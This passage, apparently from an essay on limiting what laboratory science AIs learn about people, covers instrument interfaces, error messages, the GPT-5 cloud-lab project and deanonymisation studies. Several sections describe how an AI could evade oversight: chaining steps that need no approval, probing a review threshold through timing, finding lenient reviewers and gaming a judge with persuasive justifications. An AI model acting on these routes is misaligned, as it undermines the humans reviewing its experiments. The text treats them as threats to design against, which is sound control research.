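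Coscientist controlled a liquid-handling robot, the Opentrons OT-2, whose manual was too long to give the model all at once. The team used an embedding model to turn each section of the manual into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sections on similar subjects. For each query from the Planner, software converted the query in the same way and returned the sections with the most similar lists. This search was critical for using the robot's heater-shaker, which came out after GPT-4's training data ended. In one run, Coscientist wrote code with the wrong name for a heater-shaker command, then corrected it after consulting the manual, and the protocol ran.

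Emerald's SLL was harder because GPT-4 didn't know the language at all. Boiko and colleagues tried three things:

- They gave Coscientist Emerald's guide to its experiment functions and made requests in plain English. It found the right functions in every case.
- A second copy of GPT-4 read the full documentation for ExperimentHPLC, kept the code and summarised the rest. The Planner wrote an SLL command from the summary, and Emerald ran it on a caffeine sample.
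- They supplied a catalogue of 1,110 stock samples. A search for "acetonitrile" returned all the relevant ones.

The caffeine command worked, although an air bubble went into the instrument with the sample. Emerald's software had chosen most of the settings, including the column and the solvents. One successful run is also weak evidence of how reliably GPT-4 could write SLL.

The Planner read GPT-4's summary of Emerald's manual instead of the manual itself, which probably narrowed the channel. The data-processing inequality doesn't guarantee this, because GPT-4 drew on its training as well as the manual when it wrote the summary. Coscientist's web search was a much wider channel, and it retrieved Wikipedia pages about half the time.

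An AI can't skip the documentation. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (2023) reports that GPT-3, given no description of the chemistry protocol language XDL, failed to translate any of ten experiments into it and mostly just rephrased the English. Newer models are far better, and their training data may include SLL, now that Emerald has opened it to researchers. But that data can't include the limits of an instrument that a laboratory installed last week.

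### Drivers, tags and specifications

Reading a different manual for every instrument becomes less practical as the number of instruments grows, so several groups have proposed standard descriptions. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard uses drivers, which are programs that translate between a computer and a device. Each driver offers simple commands to read values, such as the current temperature, or write them, such as a new target temperature. It also announces the device in a standard format so agents can find it on a network.

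These parts are formal, but the driver also contains tags, in which users describe the device in ordinary language. The tags record facts that an agent couldn't work out from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Much of this knowledge has existed only in paper manuals, on somebody's computer or in people's heads. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them. The driver then generates a reference file covering what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the software enforces.

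Suppose a user writes, "Arm weighs 4.2 kg. Don't trust the left gripper, Tom never recalibrates it." The agent learns only about the arm if the reference file contains just the weight and a warning about the gripper. Copying the user's words into the file would also tell the agent about Tom and what a colleague thinks of him, even if a program generated the file. The interviews are a further problem because an agent that conducts them talks to people about how they work. A laboratory could use one agent for the interviews and give the science AI only the finished file.

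An AI can also learn from the device itself. Anthropic describes how Claude adjusted a laser, watched through a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. This is an attractive way to teach an AI that should know little about people, but it takes time and would be a dangerous way to learn which chemicals explode.

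Some evidence suggests that structured descriptions can replace most of the prose. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, connected Claude models to software that runs automated laboratories. The models received specifications of the available devices and tasks, with the permitted values of each parameter. In 65 trials on a simulated laboratory that mixes colours, 97 per cent of the protocols were correct at the first attempt. For a real robotic chemistry platform, the team gave the model 10 device definitions and 16 task definitions condensed from the source code, but not the code itself. The model still wrote correct calibration and solubility protocols at the first attempt, although nobody ran them on the robots.

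Most of the errors came from assumptions about what the scientist wanted. The agent had learned the commands from the specification, but it could learn the purpose of an experiment only from a person. When asked to optimise a crystallisation, it tried to maximise only the yield, whereas the platform's developers had also cared about purity and removing impurities. When it had a tool for asking questions, the agent noticed the gap and asked.

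These results also depend on Claude's prior training. A task called "Centrifuge Sample" needs little explanation for a model trained on thousands of methods sections, but a model with no English would need to learn that centrifuging makes heavy particles sink.

### Typed fields and their rejections

Typed fields are closed fields like Autoprotocol's, often with a minimum and a maximum. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) applies them to electron microscopes. Its server gives a language model 30 tools, each with a schema that fixes the names, types, units and limits of its fields. A validator checks every request before it reaches the microscope and rejects any field that isn't in the schema.

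In one test, an agent was told to tilt the microscope's stage to 95 degrees. The validator returned "alpha_deg must be ≤ 80", which contains only the field name and the limit. The agent reported this and suggested an angle within the range.

The software passed all 120 tests that didn't involve a language model. In another 15 tests, a small model issued the commands. Between 12 and 15 of these passed, depending on the run, and the rest failed because the model put steps in the wrong order. In a single further run, five small open models each passed all 15. Every test used a simulated microscope, so these results show that small models can use a typed interface, but not how well it would work on a real instrument.

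The server also includes six "skills", written procedures for common jobs such as aligning the beam. Dos Reis and Dravid chose workflows they had seen microscope users follow. An AI that reads the skills learns how microscopists usually work, even though every command in them is typed.

In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a broader protocol between AI agents and instruments. Each instrument publishes a card that lists its capabilities, physical limits and calibration, and every quantity must have a unit. The card also gives each operation's safety class and whether the operation is reversible. LAP is still a design, and Zhu and colleagues have not measured the benefits they argue for.

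LAP allows natural language in a few places. The cards include "intent tags" such as "phase identification", which help an agent match a goal to an operation. An optional method, intent.resolve, accepts a goal in ordinary English and returns a typed order for the agent to confirm, along with any assumptions it made. If the goal is too vague, it returns questions, such as whether the scan should be fine or coarse. An AI that writes typed orders directly doesn't need this method, so a laboratory that wants a narrow interface can switch it off.

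Each of LAP's 14 error codes can carry at most log2(14), or about 3.8 bits, by itself, but many come with extra data. An agent that exceeds a physical limit receives the parameter and the limit. An agent that asks for a busy instrument receives the identifier of whoever reserved it and the time the reservation ends. If each scientist in a laboratory has their own agent, the second reply shows who is using the instrument and until when. The AI needs only the end time to plan its work, so the laboratory could leave out the identifier.

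The approvals seem more concerning. Before a hazardous operation, the AI must obtain a digital token signed by a human safety authority and pass it to the instrument. The token includes the authority's identifier and the time of signing, so after a few hundred approvals the AI could work out who approves which kinds of request and how quickly. Zhu and colleagues worry about authorities who sign without reading and about operators worn down by too many requests. An AI that handles the tokens would be well placed to notice both. The laboratory could avoid this by sending the token directly from the authority to the instrument.

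### A scale of error messages

Error messages range from a bare code to a personal note. The following invented examples all concern an AI that asks a plate heater for 95 °C when the limit is 80 °C:

| Form | Example | Human-related information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Bare code | `E17` | Almost none, unless the code stands for something a person did |
| Code with the failing field | `E17 temperature=95 max=80` | Purposes and conventions: somebody chose the limit |
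| Explanatory sentence | "Plates can warp above 80 °C, so most users stay at 75." | Purposes and conventions; thought and communication: what the writer expects readers to overlook |
| Stack trace | `/home/jmorales/assay_team/quick_fix/heater.py, line 212` | Particular people; roles and organisations; a little about how they work |
| Note from staff | "I'll allow it this once, but ask Priya next time. She's had lids melt." | All four kinds |

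A stack trace lists the parts of a program that were running when it failed. Programmers use it to find the fault, and its file paths may include the username of whoever installed the software. The path in this example includes a name and a team, and suggests that somebody was in a hurry. An AI that can't edit the heater's software has little use for any of this, so stack traces are probably the easiest item on the scale to give up.

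The staff note is the most revealing because it shows that one employee makes exceptions and another is stricter, which an AI could use to find a lenient reviewer. It also includes the useful fact that lids can melt.

A message's format only roughly indicates its contents. A bare code could mean "technician refused", and a stack trace from well-configured software might contain no names. A laboratory therefore has to read its own messages before deciding which to pass on.

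### How much detail an AI needs to recover

Shortening a laboratory's error messages may make the AI worse at correcting its mistakes. *PRISM* describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory in which a language model writes commands for several robots and software tests them in a physics simulation of the laboratory. If a robot arm hits something, the simulator returns an English sentence naming the objects that collided. The model receives this as a new message and revises its protocol.

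The researchers tested six models on PCR, a method for copying DNA. GPT-5 wrote a workable protocol on the first attempt. The other five wrote protocols that put plates into instruments without opening them first. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two attempts, because after one collision they corrected the mistake everywhere it occurred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the step in the error message and needed three.

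Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also passed the simulation on its third attempt, but its protocol left the seal on the plate during the reading. The simulator doesn't check for this, so a researcher had to write an extra error message by hand.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find its own mistakes without the simulator. It noticed that two plates would end up in the same plate reader and revised the protocol twice. It then declared the protocol ready, although the robots would still have pushed plates into closed instruments. The test covered only one model and one deliberately difficult task, and current models would probably do better. But the result suggests that an AI can need feedback about the physical world even when it reasons well.

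That feedback doesn't have to be in English. A message such as `COLLISION plate_1 thermocycler_lid` contains the same facts as the simulator's sentence. The sentence may be easier for a language model to use, but the researchers didn't compare the two.

Direct comparisons of error messages come mostly from software tasks. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compares a generic failure notice with messages that give the cause and messages that also suggest a repair. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. When the agent's own call was wrong, for example because of a missing field or a wrong unit, the more detailed messages changed the recovery rate by no more than four percentage points. Agents that had picked the wrong tool recovered 80 per cent of the time with the generic notice and 81 per cent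 when the message gave the cause.

Other failures gave very different results. When agents had made too many requests in a short time, 59 per cent recovered after the generic notice but only 5 per cent after a message that gave the cause. Agents plausibly tried again after the generic notice but took the cause as a reason to stop. One version of a message with the correct repair step raised recovery to 88 per cent, but another left it at 6 per cent. When a permission was missing, 53 per cent recovered after a message that named the login tool, against 28 per cent after "Please re-authorize to continue." In both cases, agents seem to need a precise next action, which a code can specify as well as a sentence.

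Earlier work found more benefit from detailed error messages. In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, GPT-3 did better with a list of specific errors than when told only that its XDL was incorrect, and it also needed to see its previous attempt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that sorting errors into six types, each with its own advice, worked substantially better than a single "try again" message. Without such advice, the agent often apologised instead of attempting a repair. Laboratories have many internal rules, and *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) argues that specific guidance matters most for rules that exist only inside one organisation, because a model can't have learned them in training.

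Hiding past errors from an AI altogether seems to be a mistake. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) tested two small models that search for information. When past errors were hidden, the share of faulty calls rose from 18.6 to 22.6 per cent in one model and from 20.4 to 24.6 per cent in the other. The models also made more faulty calls when they saw vague page titles instead of exact web addresses, which mildly supports giving an AI exact identifiers for its samples instead of human-written labels.

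A laboratory may be able to help agents recover from errors without giving them more information. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that presenting the same error content differently, for instance as a new user message, could change what the agent did. Agents should often repeat a call after a temporary fault, but five of the six open models tested did so in at most 37 per cent of cases when the error stayed in the tool's reply. A gateway could change how errors are presented automatically.

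These studies suggest that agents need to know what failed and what they can do about it, which usually doesn't require information about people. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison in a cloud laboratory, where faults are messier. When Genentech tested the Model Hardware Standard on a protein assay, foam in the samples caused errors that Claude mistook for software bugs until the researchers explained the cause.

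In the existing evidence, the models that recover best from short error messages are capable language models, which already know a great deal about people. An AI that had learned only chemistry and physics might need much more explanation.

### Compiling the manual into a grammar

One remedy is to turn the documentation into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which orders are valid. For a laboratory with a single incubator, it might be:

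```
order  =  "incubate" plate temp time
plate  =  "p1" | "p2" | "p3"
temp   =  "4"  | "25" | "37"       (degrees Celsius)
time   =  "10" | "20" | "30"       (minutes)
```

The vertical bars separate the permitted choices. This grammar allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 orders, so each order can carry at most 4.8 bits.

The laboratory can then constrain the AI's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid order and blocks the rest. After "incubate p2", the model can write only 4, 25 or 37. It can't misspell a command or ask for 95 °C, so the laboratory never has to send an error message about either. Constrained output would also have helped in one of Boiko and colleagues' tests, where GPT-3.5 failed to produce valid JSON so often that there were very few results to analyse.

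The closest working example is probably the system in *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which ran a real conductivity experiment in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. The scientist or AI specifies the mixtures and measurements. A compiler checks them against the state of the laboratory and translates them into commands for each device, so the AI has much less documentation to read. For example, some centrifuges take their speed in revolutions per minute and others as a multiple of gravity, and converting between the two depends on the rotor. The compiler can handle the conversion, so the AI doesn't need either manual.

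Somebody still has to read the manuals to write the grammar's rules. Another language model could do it, but it might put explanations or people's names into the grammar, so a person should check the result. The laboratory would also have to update the grammar whenever it bought an instrument or changed a limit.

A grammar ensures that an order is valid, but not that it is sensible. The example above doesn't explain what incubation does or why the AI might choose 37 °C. An AI that lacks this knowledge could practise in a simulator, but the one in *PRISM* covers only robots and solid objects, not liquids, chemistry or biology. The AI would have to learn about those from experimental data or carefully selected text.

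Coded errors would complement a grammar by covering problems its rules can't prevent, such as a missing plate or a jammed lid. A program would look up each internal error in a fixed table and return a code, the affected field or object, and the available actions. The full message, including the stack trace, would go to a log that only staff can read.

Older equipment may produce thousands of different messages that nobody has time to classify. A language model could filter them cheaply. In the MCP study, GPT-6 Luna processed 949 messages for nine US cents. It removed the suggested repair from 752 of the 764 messages where the repair could be separated from the cause, but it left the rest word for word in only 548. A filter that rewrites messages can introduce its own phrasing and assumptions, so a fixed table is safer wherever the laboratory can make one.

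### Human purposes in a grammar

Critics could reply that a grammar is still a human document because people chose its operations, units and limits. Even without a manual, the list of commands may hint at what the experiments are for.

The amount and kind of information both matter. Suppose a grammar has 30 commands with five fields each, and describing each field's type, unit and limits takes 40 bits. The descriptions then total 6,000 bits, compared with about 100,000 in a long manual. Most of the 6,000 bits would describe the equipment, whereas a manual also contains warnings, jokes, excuses and advice.

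A laboratory could replace every name in the grammar with a random code to find out what information remains. In dos Reis and Dravid's schemas, the stage can tilt by up to 80 degrees, and an exposure can last from 0.001 to 60 seconds. From these limits alone, an AI might notice that the designers liked round numbers and that the number 60 meant something to them. This seems unlikely to help it get a bad result past a reviewer.

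The reply is stronger for rules about oversight. An AI can learn from LAP's safety classes which operations need a person's approval. Zhu and colleagues point out that individually safe steps can be dangerous in combination. An AI that wanted to avoid scrutiny could use the classes to build its plan entirely from steps that nobody has to approve.

Leaving the classes out of the grammar would help only partly, because the AI could discover them by placing orders. Suppose a laboratory sends every order above a certain cost to a reviewer, and the AI can tell from the delay which orders were reviewed. If the threshold is between £0 and £1,000, the AI can locate it to within a pound with ten orders, each halving the remaining range. The laboratory could make every order wait equally long, which would slow the research, or watch for a series of orders whose costs converge on a single figure.

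## GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

An interface that starts out narrow may widen once people depend on it for results. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, ran GPT-5 on Ginkgo's cloud laboratory for six months and described the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, published in February 2026. The project is the closest real case to a science AI that orders experiments through a restricted language. GPT-5 started with a form for mixing chemicals and later gained access to the internet.

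The task was to make a protein as cheaply as possible by cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells by mixing DNA with lysate (an extract of broken-open bacteria) and chemicals such as salts, sugars and amino acids. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much a reaction has produced. Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, which had tested 1,231 mixtures, held the record for the lowest cost (*Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*).

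Jewett's mixture cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein per litre, or $698 per gram. GPT-5's best mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram. Jewett's figure comes from his group's own publication, not from a side-by-side test. Staff prepared the reactions for GPT-5's best result by hand in small tubes. The same mixture yielded only 0.29 grams per litre in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it. The two companies funded the study, and all its authors work or used to work for them.

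### A form for mixing chemicals

GPT-5 wrote its designs as JSON files, one for each plate of 384 wells. Software checked the files against a schema written with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. One part of the schema covered the plate's layout and controls, another the individual reactions and the number of copies of each, and a third the reagents and their permitted volumes. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface* includes an example with a single mixture, which contains this information:

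| Part of the file | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Plate identifier | 20260203-example |
| Plate size | 16 rows and 24 columns |
| Mixture | Number 71, an experimental sample |
| Copies of the mixture | 1 |
| Ingredients, in nanolitres | 2,900 of potassium glutamate, 1,200 of ribose, 600 of water, 100 of spermidine and 13 others |

The 17 ingredients made up 11 microlitres of each 20-microlitre reaction. The other 9 microlitres were normally fixed: 5 of lysate, 2 of DNA and 2 of a basic buffer. A standard plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, and the remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the protein.

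This interface is narrower than Autoprotocol or SLL. GPT-5 couldn't choose an instrument, a temperature or the order of the steps, because Ginkgo's staff had written the instrument protocols and software filled in each design. The companies did this so that GPT-5 would explore the chemistry instead of debugging robots. The AI fills in the plate's identifier itself, although the identifier looks like an open field.

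Some designs failed validation, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Two of the 480 plates the laboratory ran over six rounds still had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 overwrote the fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the reactions exceeded 20 microlitres. In the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so each well contained only glucose and ribose and made no protein.

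Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* also describes what is probably the first of these mistakes. It reports that GPT-5 set the amount of water to a negative number, and that Ginkgo's technicians noticed but ran the experiments anyway. The team later changed the schema to reject the oversized design. An AI that received results from an invalid design, and later saw the validator reject the same design, could infer that somebody had let the mistake through and then changed the rule. Even a validator can therefore carry a little information about people if they revise it during a project.

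### Yields and nothing else

GPT-5 received very different amounts of information in the six rounds, which the companies call Steps 0 to 5.

| Step | Plates | What GPT-5 received |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | No example reactions or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | Yields from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Earlier yields and some new reagents to choose from |
| 3 | 48 | Internet access, a computer, Jewett's preprint, the schema's code and much more laboratory data |
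| 4 | 62 | Much the same kinds of information as in Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | Much the same again, with a new method of choosing among its designs |

The number of mixtures is less clear. The counts for the six steps add up to 28,008, but the paper gives their total as 29,527. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580 plates, presumably including tests outside the 480 plates.

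In Steps 0 to 2, the laboratory returned a JSON file of protein yields. Yields mostly reflect chemistry and noise, but can also reflect how well staff prepared the reagents. The yields of identical reactions varied by more than 40 per cent in early plates, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent after staff improved the reagents. GPT-5 could have inferred from the yields alone that something about the preparation had changed, but not who had changed it or why.

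Using this narrow file, GPT-5 found cheaper mixtures with similar yields in Step 1 and improved both cost and yield in Step 2. It also suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA, called NTPs, with cheaper ones called NMPs. The same replacement was central to Jewett's recipe, which GPT-5 had not yet received. Jewett's preprint came out six days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it could hardly have been in the training data.

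This is encouraging for narrow interfaces, but GPT-5 had learned chemistry from human writing. An AI that had never read a biology paper might have needed many more plates to achieve the same results.

### The notebook beside the schema

GPT-5 could also communicate with the staff in prose through the laboratory notebook entries it wrote. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty called reading the first one a "really, really wild moment" (Riddle (2026), in *Researchers are building AI-powered robot labs. What does this mean for science?*). The example the companies published covers earlier results, the reasons for including or leaving out each reagent, and ideas for cheaper mixtures.

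Staff read these entries and acted on them. When GPT-5 criticised the variation between identical reactions, they diluted some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also changed others that tended to form solid particles. GPT-5 suggested so many reagents outside the permitted list that staff asked it to rank them, then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list for Step 2 or Step 3.

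GPT-5 therefore learned indirectly from the list how people had responded to its requests. If each of the 20 entries in the published ranking either appears on the new list or doesn't, the list can carry at most 20 bits about the staff's decisions. Most of that information was probably about suppliers, since the staff couldn't buy most of the enzymes GPT-5 had suggested. An AI can't tell from an enzyme's absence whether nobody sells it, it costs too much, or a scientist thought it was a bad idea.

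Over many rounds, though, an AI could learn through the reagent list how to persuade staff. It might find that they buy a reagent more often when the entry cites a paper or mentions the expected saving first. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 did this, and six rounds would have given it few chances. But a laboratory that orders experiments every day could run the same arrangement for years, with a schema that allows no prose.

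Persuasive writing could also affect which plates the laboratory ran. In Steps 0 to 2, another language model acted as the principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group. It criticised each design and its justification, and the team used its scores to select designs. In Step 5, the team instead graded GPT-5's reasoning with a rubric written by human experts. The best mixtures came from some designs that the model had scored high and some that it had scored low, so a high score was not clear evidence of good chemistry.

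This is a small version of the audit problem that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. An AI that could see which of its designs were selected might learn to write justifications the judge liked, without improving the mixtures. In Steps 3 and 4, the team chose at random among the designs that passed validation, and performance still improved. The AI can't learn a judge's preferences from random choices, so choosing at random is an attractive option when experiments are cheap and the schema excludes dangerous ones.

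### Everything a human scientist would have

The interface became much wider in Step 3. In the interview *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty described the new inputs as "everything a human scientist would have access to". GPT-5 got internet access, a computer with data analysis tools, and Jewett's preprint. It also received raw fluorescence readings, control results, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors, instrument protocols and settings, and the actual incubation time of each plate.

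Because GPT-5 now had a computer, the team could also give it the schema's code, which they did partly to return more data. Each addition made sense if the goal was cheaper protein, and nobody had a reason to object because nobody was trying to limit GPT-5's information about people.

Internet access matters most here, because a model that can search the web can look up the laboratory, its staff, the scientists whose record it is trying to beat, and anything else people have written down. Removing a technician's name from a results file achieves very little if the model has this access. The laboratory data are still worth examining, because a laboratory could provide them to a model without internet access and might consider them harmless.

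Reactions were supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 had a good scientific reason to see the incubation times, because the extra hours could affect the yield. But the times also reflected how much work other people had ordered. If the laboratory records times to the minute, a time between 20 and 30 hours has about 600 possible values and can carry up to 9.2 bits of information. An AI that saw a year of incubation times could probably identify the laboratory's busy seasons, and perhaps the weeks before major deadlines.

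The usual filter doesn't work here because the incubation time is part of the chemistry and also reflects demand for the laboratory. Replacing clock times with durations removes the time of day but still shows the delay. The laboratory could round incubation times to 20, 25 or 30 hours, which would limit the information they reveal to at most 1.6 bits. It could also reserve an incubator so that every plate takes 20 hours, but the incubator would then sometimes be empty while other customers waited.

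Lot numbers raise a similar difficulty. If a yield drops because someone opened a new batch of lysate, an AI that doesn't know this may attribute the drop to its own recipe. But eight people prepared lysate for the project, and if each batch had one maker, its lot number could carry up to 3 bits about who made it. The AI could then compare the makers' work. The number wouldn't reveal their names, although the published paper lists the people who did each job.

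The instrument protocols mainly contain technical details, along with some of Ginkgo's habits. Records of liquid-handling errors also mostly describe machines, and from these alone an AI could learn only which wells to distrust. But a badly loaded plate might cause an error, and an AI that could compare the records with a staff rota might learn who tends to make such mistakes.

### Why the jump at Step 3 settles little

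Performance jumped in Step 3, but the study can't establish that the narrow file had been limiting GPT-5, because the team also switched to a different plasmid, the ring of DNA that encodes the protein, and improved the way it made lysate. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that the jump came only after the team "took the gloves off" and made all of these changes at once. Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own but said it was hard to know how much his group's work had helped.

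The improvement had several possible causes, and the study gives no way to separate their effects. Better lysate could raise yields even if GPT-5 learned nothing new. The preprint could have given GPT-5 a good starting recipe, which would have helped even without the extra laboratory data. Access to a computer could have mattered most, since software makes it much easier to find patterns in thousands of reactions.

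A cleaner test would fix the model, the plasmid and the lysate, and vary only the information:

| | No preprint or internet | Preprint and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Yields only | Group A | Group B |
| Yields and full laboratory data | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with C, and B with D, would show how much the extra laboratory data helped. Splitting the 48 plates used in Step 3 equally would give each group 12, enough for up to 936 mixtures. Every group should have the same computer and analysis software. Each group would also need several independent runs, because an AI that happens to choose a good direction in its first plates may stay ahead for the rest of the run.

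Such an experiment could show how much performance a laboratory loses by keeping the interface narrow, but not whether a narrow interface keeps an AI ignorant about people, because GPT-5 had already learned about them in training. The original study does show how an interface can widen in practice. The people running it wanted better results, and giving GPT-5 more information was the obvious thing to try.

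Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a demonstration where conference-goers could type experiments into Ginkgo's interface in plain English. Plain-English input makes a cloud laboratory easier for new customers to use, but an AI using the same interface might get prose back.

### A fixed results file

A laboratory could resist this widening by deciding exactly what the AI will receive before the project starts. After every run, a program would fill in a results file from the laboratory's records. The file would always have the same fields, with units and permitted values for each, and no free text. Nobody could add a field, attach a document or explain a bad plate in a message until the project was over.

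The file used in Steps 0 to 2 was close to this, but yields alone are too little. A better file might look like this invented example:

```
{
  "plate": "p_8c41",
  "incubation_hours": 20,
  "standard_curve": "pass",
  "lysate_batch": "B",
  "results": [
    { "sample": 71,
      "yield_g_per_L": [0.21, 0.23, 0.22, 0.05],
      "fault": ["none", "none", "none", "low_volume"] }
  ]
}
```

The four yields average about 0.18 grams per litre, but the last well received too little liquid, and the other three average 0.22. Without the fault field, the AI might reject a good mixture.

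The batch letter lets the AI distinguish a change in the lysate from a change in the recipe. Like container names, the letters should be random and new for each project. The AI could still compare batches within a project. Only pooling the lysate before the first run would prevent that, and doing so would probably be good experimental practice anyway.

OpenAI's later report, *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), describes a project with a similar division of labour. GPT-5.4 proposed experiments to Maria, another AI system connected to an automated chemistry laboratory. Maria translated the plans into detailed instructions, analysed the raw data and returned structured results to GPT-5.4. Over two rounds and 10,080 reactions, the mean yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent.

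So a model can make useful progress when another system handles the raw data. But GPT-5.4 also read the scientific literature, and human chemists selected and corrected its proposals. GPT-5.4 was not compared with a version that saw the raw data. Any filter that interprets what it passes on, as Maria does, is a less reliable barrier than a fixed program.

Jewett's preprint presented a recipe together with its authors' names, arguments and opinions about earlier work. A scientist could copy the concentrations and costs of the recipe's 12 components, along with its yield, into a small table and give the AI only that. The AI would not see the preprint's explanations, some of which might have suggested a better experiment. It would be worth testing how much that matters before assuming that an AI needs the whole paper.

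Fixing the format of the results file also leaves the notebook unrestricted. The laboratory could take reagent requests through a form that accepts only a chemical identifier and a concentration. A program could then approve any reagent that passes a safety check and that a listed supplier sells below a set price. The AI couldn't get a reagent by writing persuasively, and it would learn about catalogues and prices instead of the staff's opinions.

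The notebook is probably worth keeping, because it helps people see why the AI chose an experiment and notice when its reasoning is wrong. One compromise is to have the AI write entries for reviewers who don't choose its reagents or plates. If they find a serious problem, they can stop the project, though the AI would learn something from that too.

The hardest practical problem is choosing the fields in advance. Someone who planned this experiment around a 20-hour incubation might not have thought to report the actual time, and the AI would have compared 20-hour plates with 30-hour ones with no sign of the difference. A short pilot, with people reading the full records, would catch many such omissions. After that, someone who isn't responsible for the project's results should have to approve any new field, and it should take effect only in the next project. Some experiments would be lost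 this way, but a team with a run of bad plates couldn't fix its problem by giving the AI the whole logbook.

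## Experiments on what models recover from filtered data

A laboratory with ten years of logbooks will probably want to filter them rather than start again with a fixed results file. The simplest filter deletes names, dates and other obvious references to people. Researchers in other fields have tested how much information survives this kind of filtering in forum posts, interviews, computer programs and lists of numbers. Most of these experiments used a language model to read the filtered data, so the results don't transfer directly to an AI that is supposed to know little about people.

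### Forum posts without names

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could guess eight attributes of 520 Reddit users, such as age, income and location, from 5,814 of their comments. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves, using search engines and forum names, which the models didn't get. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 per cent of the time. In one example, somebody complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Because the labels are the researchers' own judgements, the figure partly measures how often GPT-4 agrees with careful human readers.

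The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which deleted the places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 per cent to about 55 per cent. The anonymiser worked best on the attributes that human labellers had found easiest to identify, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0 to 43.9 per cent. Where the labellers had needed to reason from context, it fell only from 77.9 to 64.2 per cent.

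*Beyond PII* (2025) describes the same weakness in browser extensions that highlight personal details before a user sends a message. They flag the name of a city but do little about a landmark that identifies it. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes newer anonymisers in which one language model rewrites the text, another tries to infer personal attributes from it, and the first revises the text in response. This could suit a laboratory, because both models can have extensive knowledge of people as long as the science AI sees only the result. Another system, IncogniText, inserts false attributes to mislead the reader. That seems unwise here, since a false time of day could change how the science AI interprets a plate that stood out overnight.

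A technician's notes probably reveal less about age or income than a Reddit history does, so there is no reason to expect the 55 per cent figure to carry over. Those attributes are also the wrong ones for the argument about audits, which concerns what people overlook and what they let pass. The pattern still seems likely to carry over, because a note such as "Slightly cloudy, probably fine, ran it anyway" shows what a technician lets pass but contains nothing for an anonymiser to delete.

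Staab and colleagues also built a chatbot that steered conversations to learn users' home location, age and sex. It guessed correctly 59.2 per cent of the time, although GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users. An AI restricted to a protocol language couldn't ask the leading questions this requires.

### Clues spread over many records

A filter that checks one record at a time can pass records that seem harmless individually but together identify somebody. Suppose a laboratory has 16 technicians, one of whom ran a certain plate. Four records show that this person works mornings, is trained on the flow cytometer, was away in August and loads racks from the left. If each fact rules out half of the remaining candidates, only one technician is left.

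*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models can infer a hidden structure from separate pieces of training data and put it into words. A developer who trains a science AI on filtered logs therefore has to consider what the model could infer from the logs as a whole.

Models can also combine clues in text they are given to read. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67 per cent, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. People who link their LinkedIn pages aren't hiding, so users who want to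 stay anonymous are probably harder to find.

The same researchers tried the agent on interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic had partly redacted the transcripts before publishing them. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct, though they couldn't be certain. An earlier attack on these interviews matched descriptions of projects to published papers.

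This is awkward for a laboratory, because an AI can't plan an experiment without knowing what the project is, and if the project is distinctive enough, its chemistry reveals which group is doing it. But the agent relied on web search, and an AI without internet access could match the project to the group only if it had learned about the group in training.

### The author of a protocol

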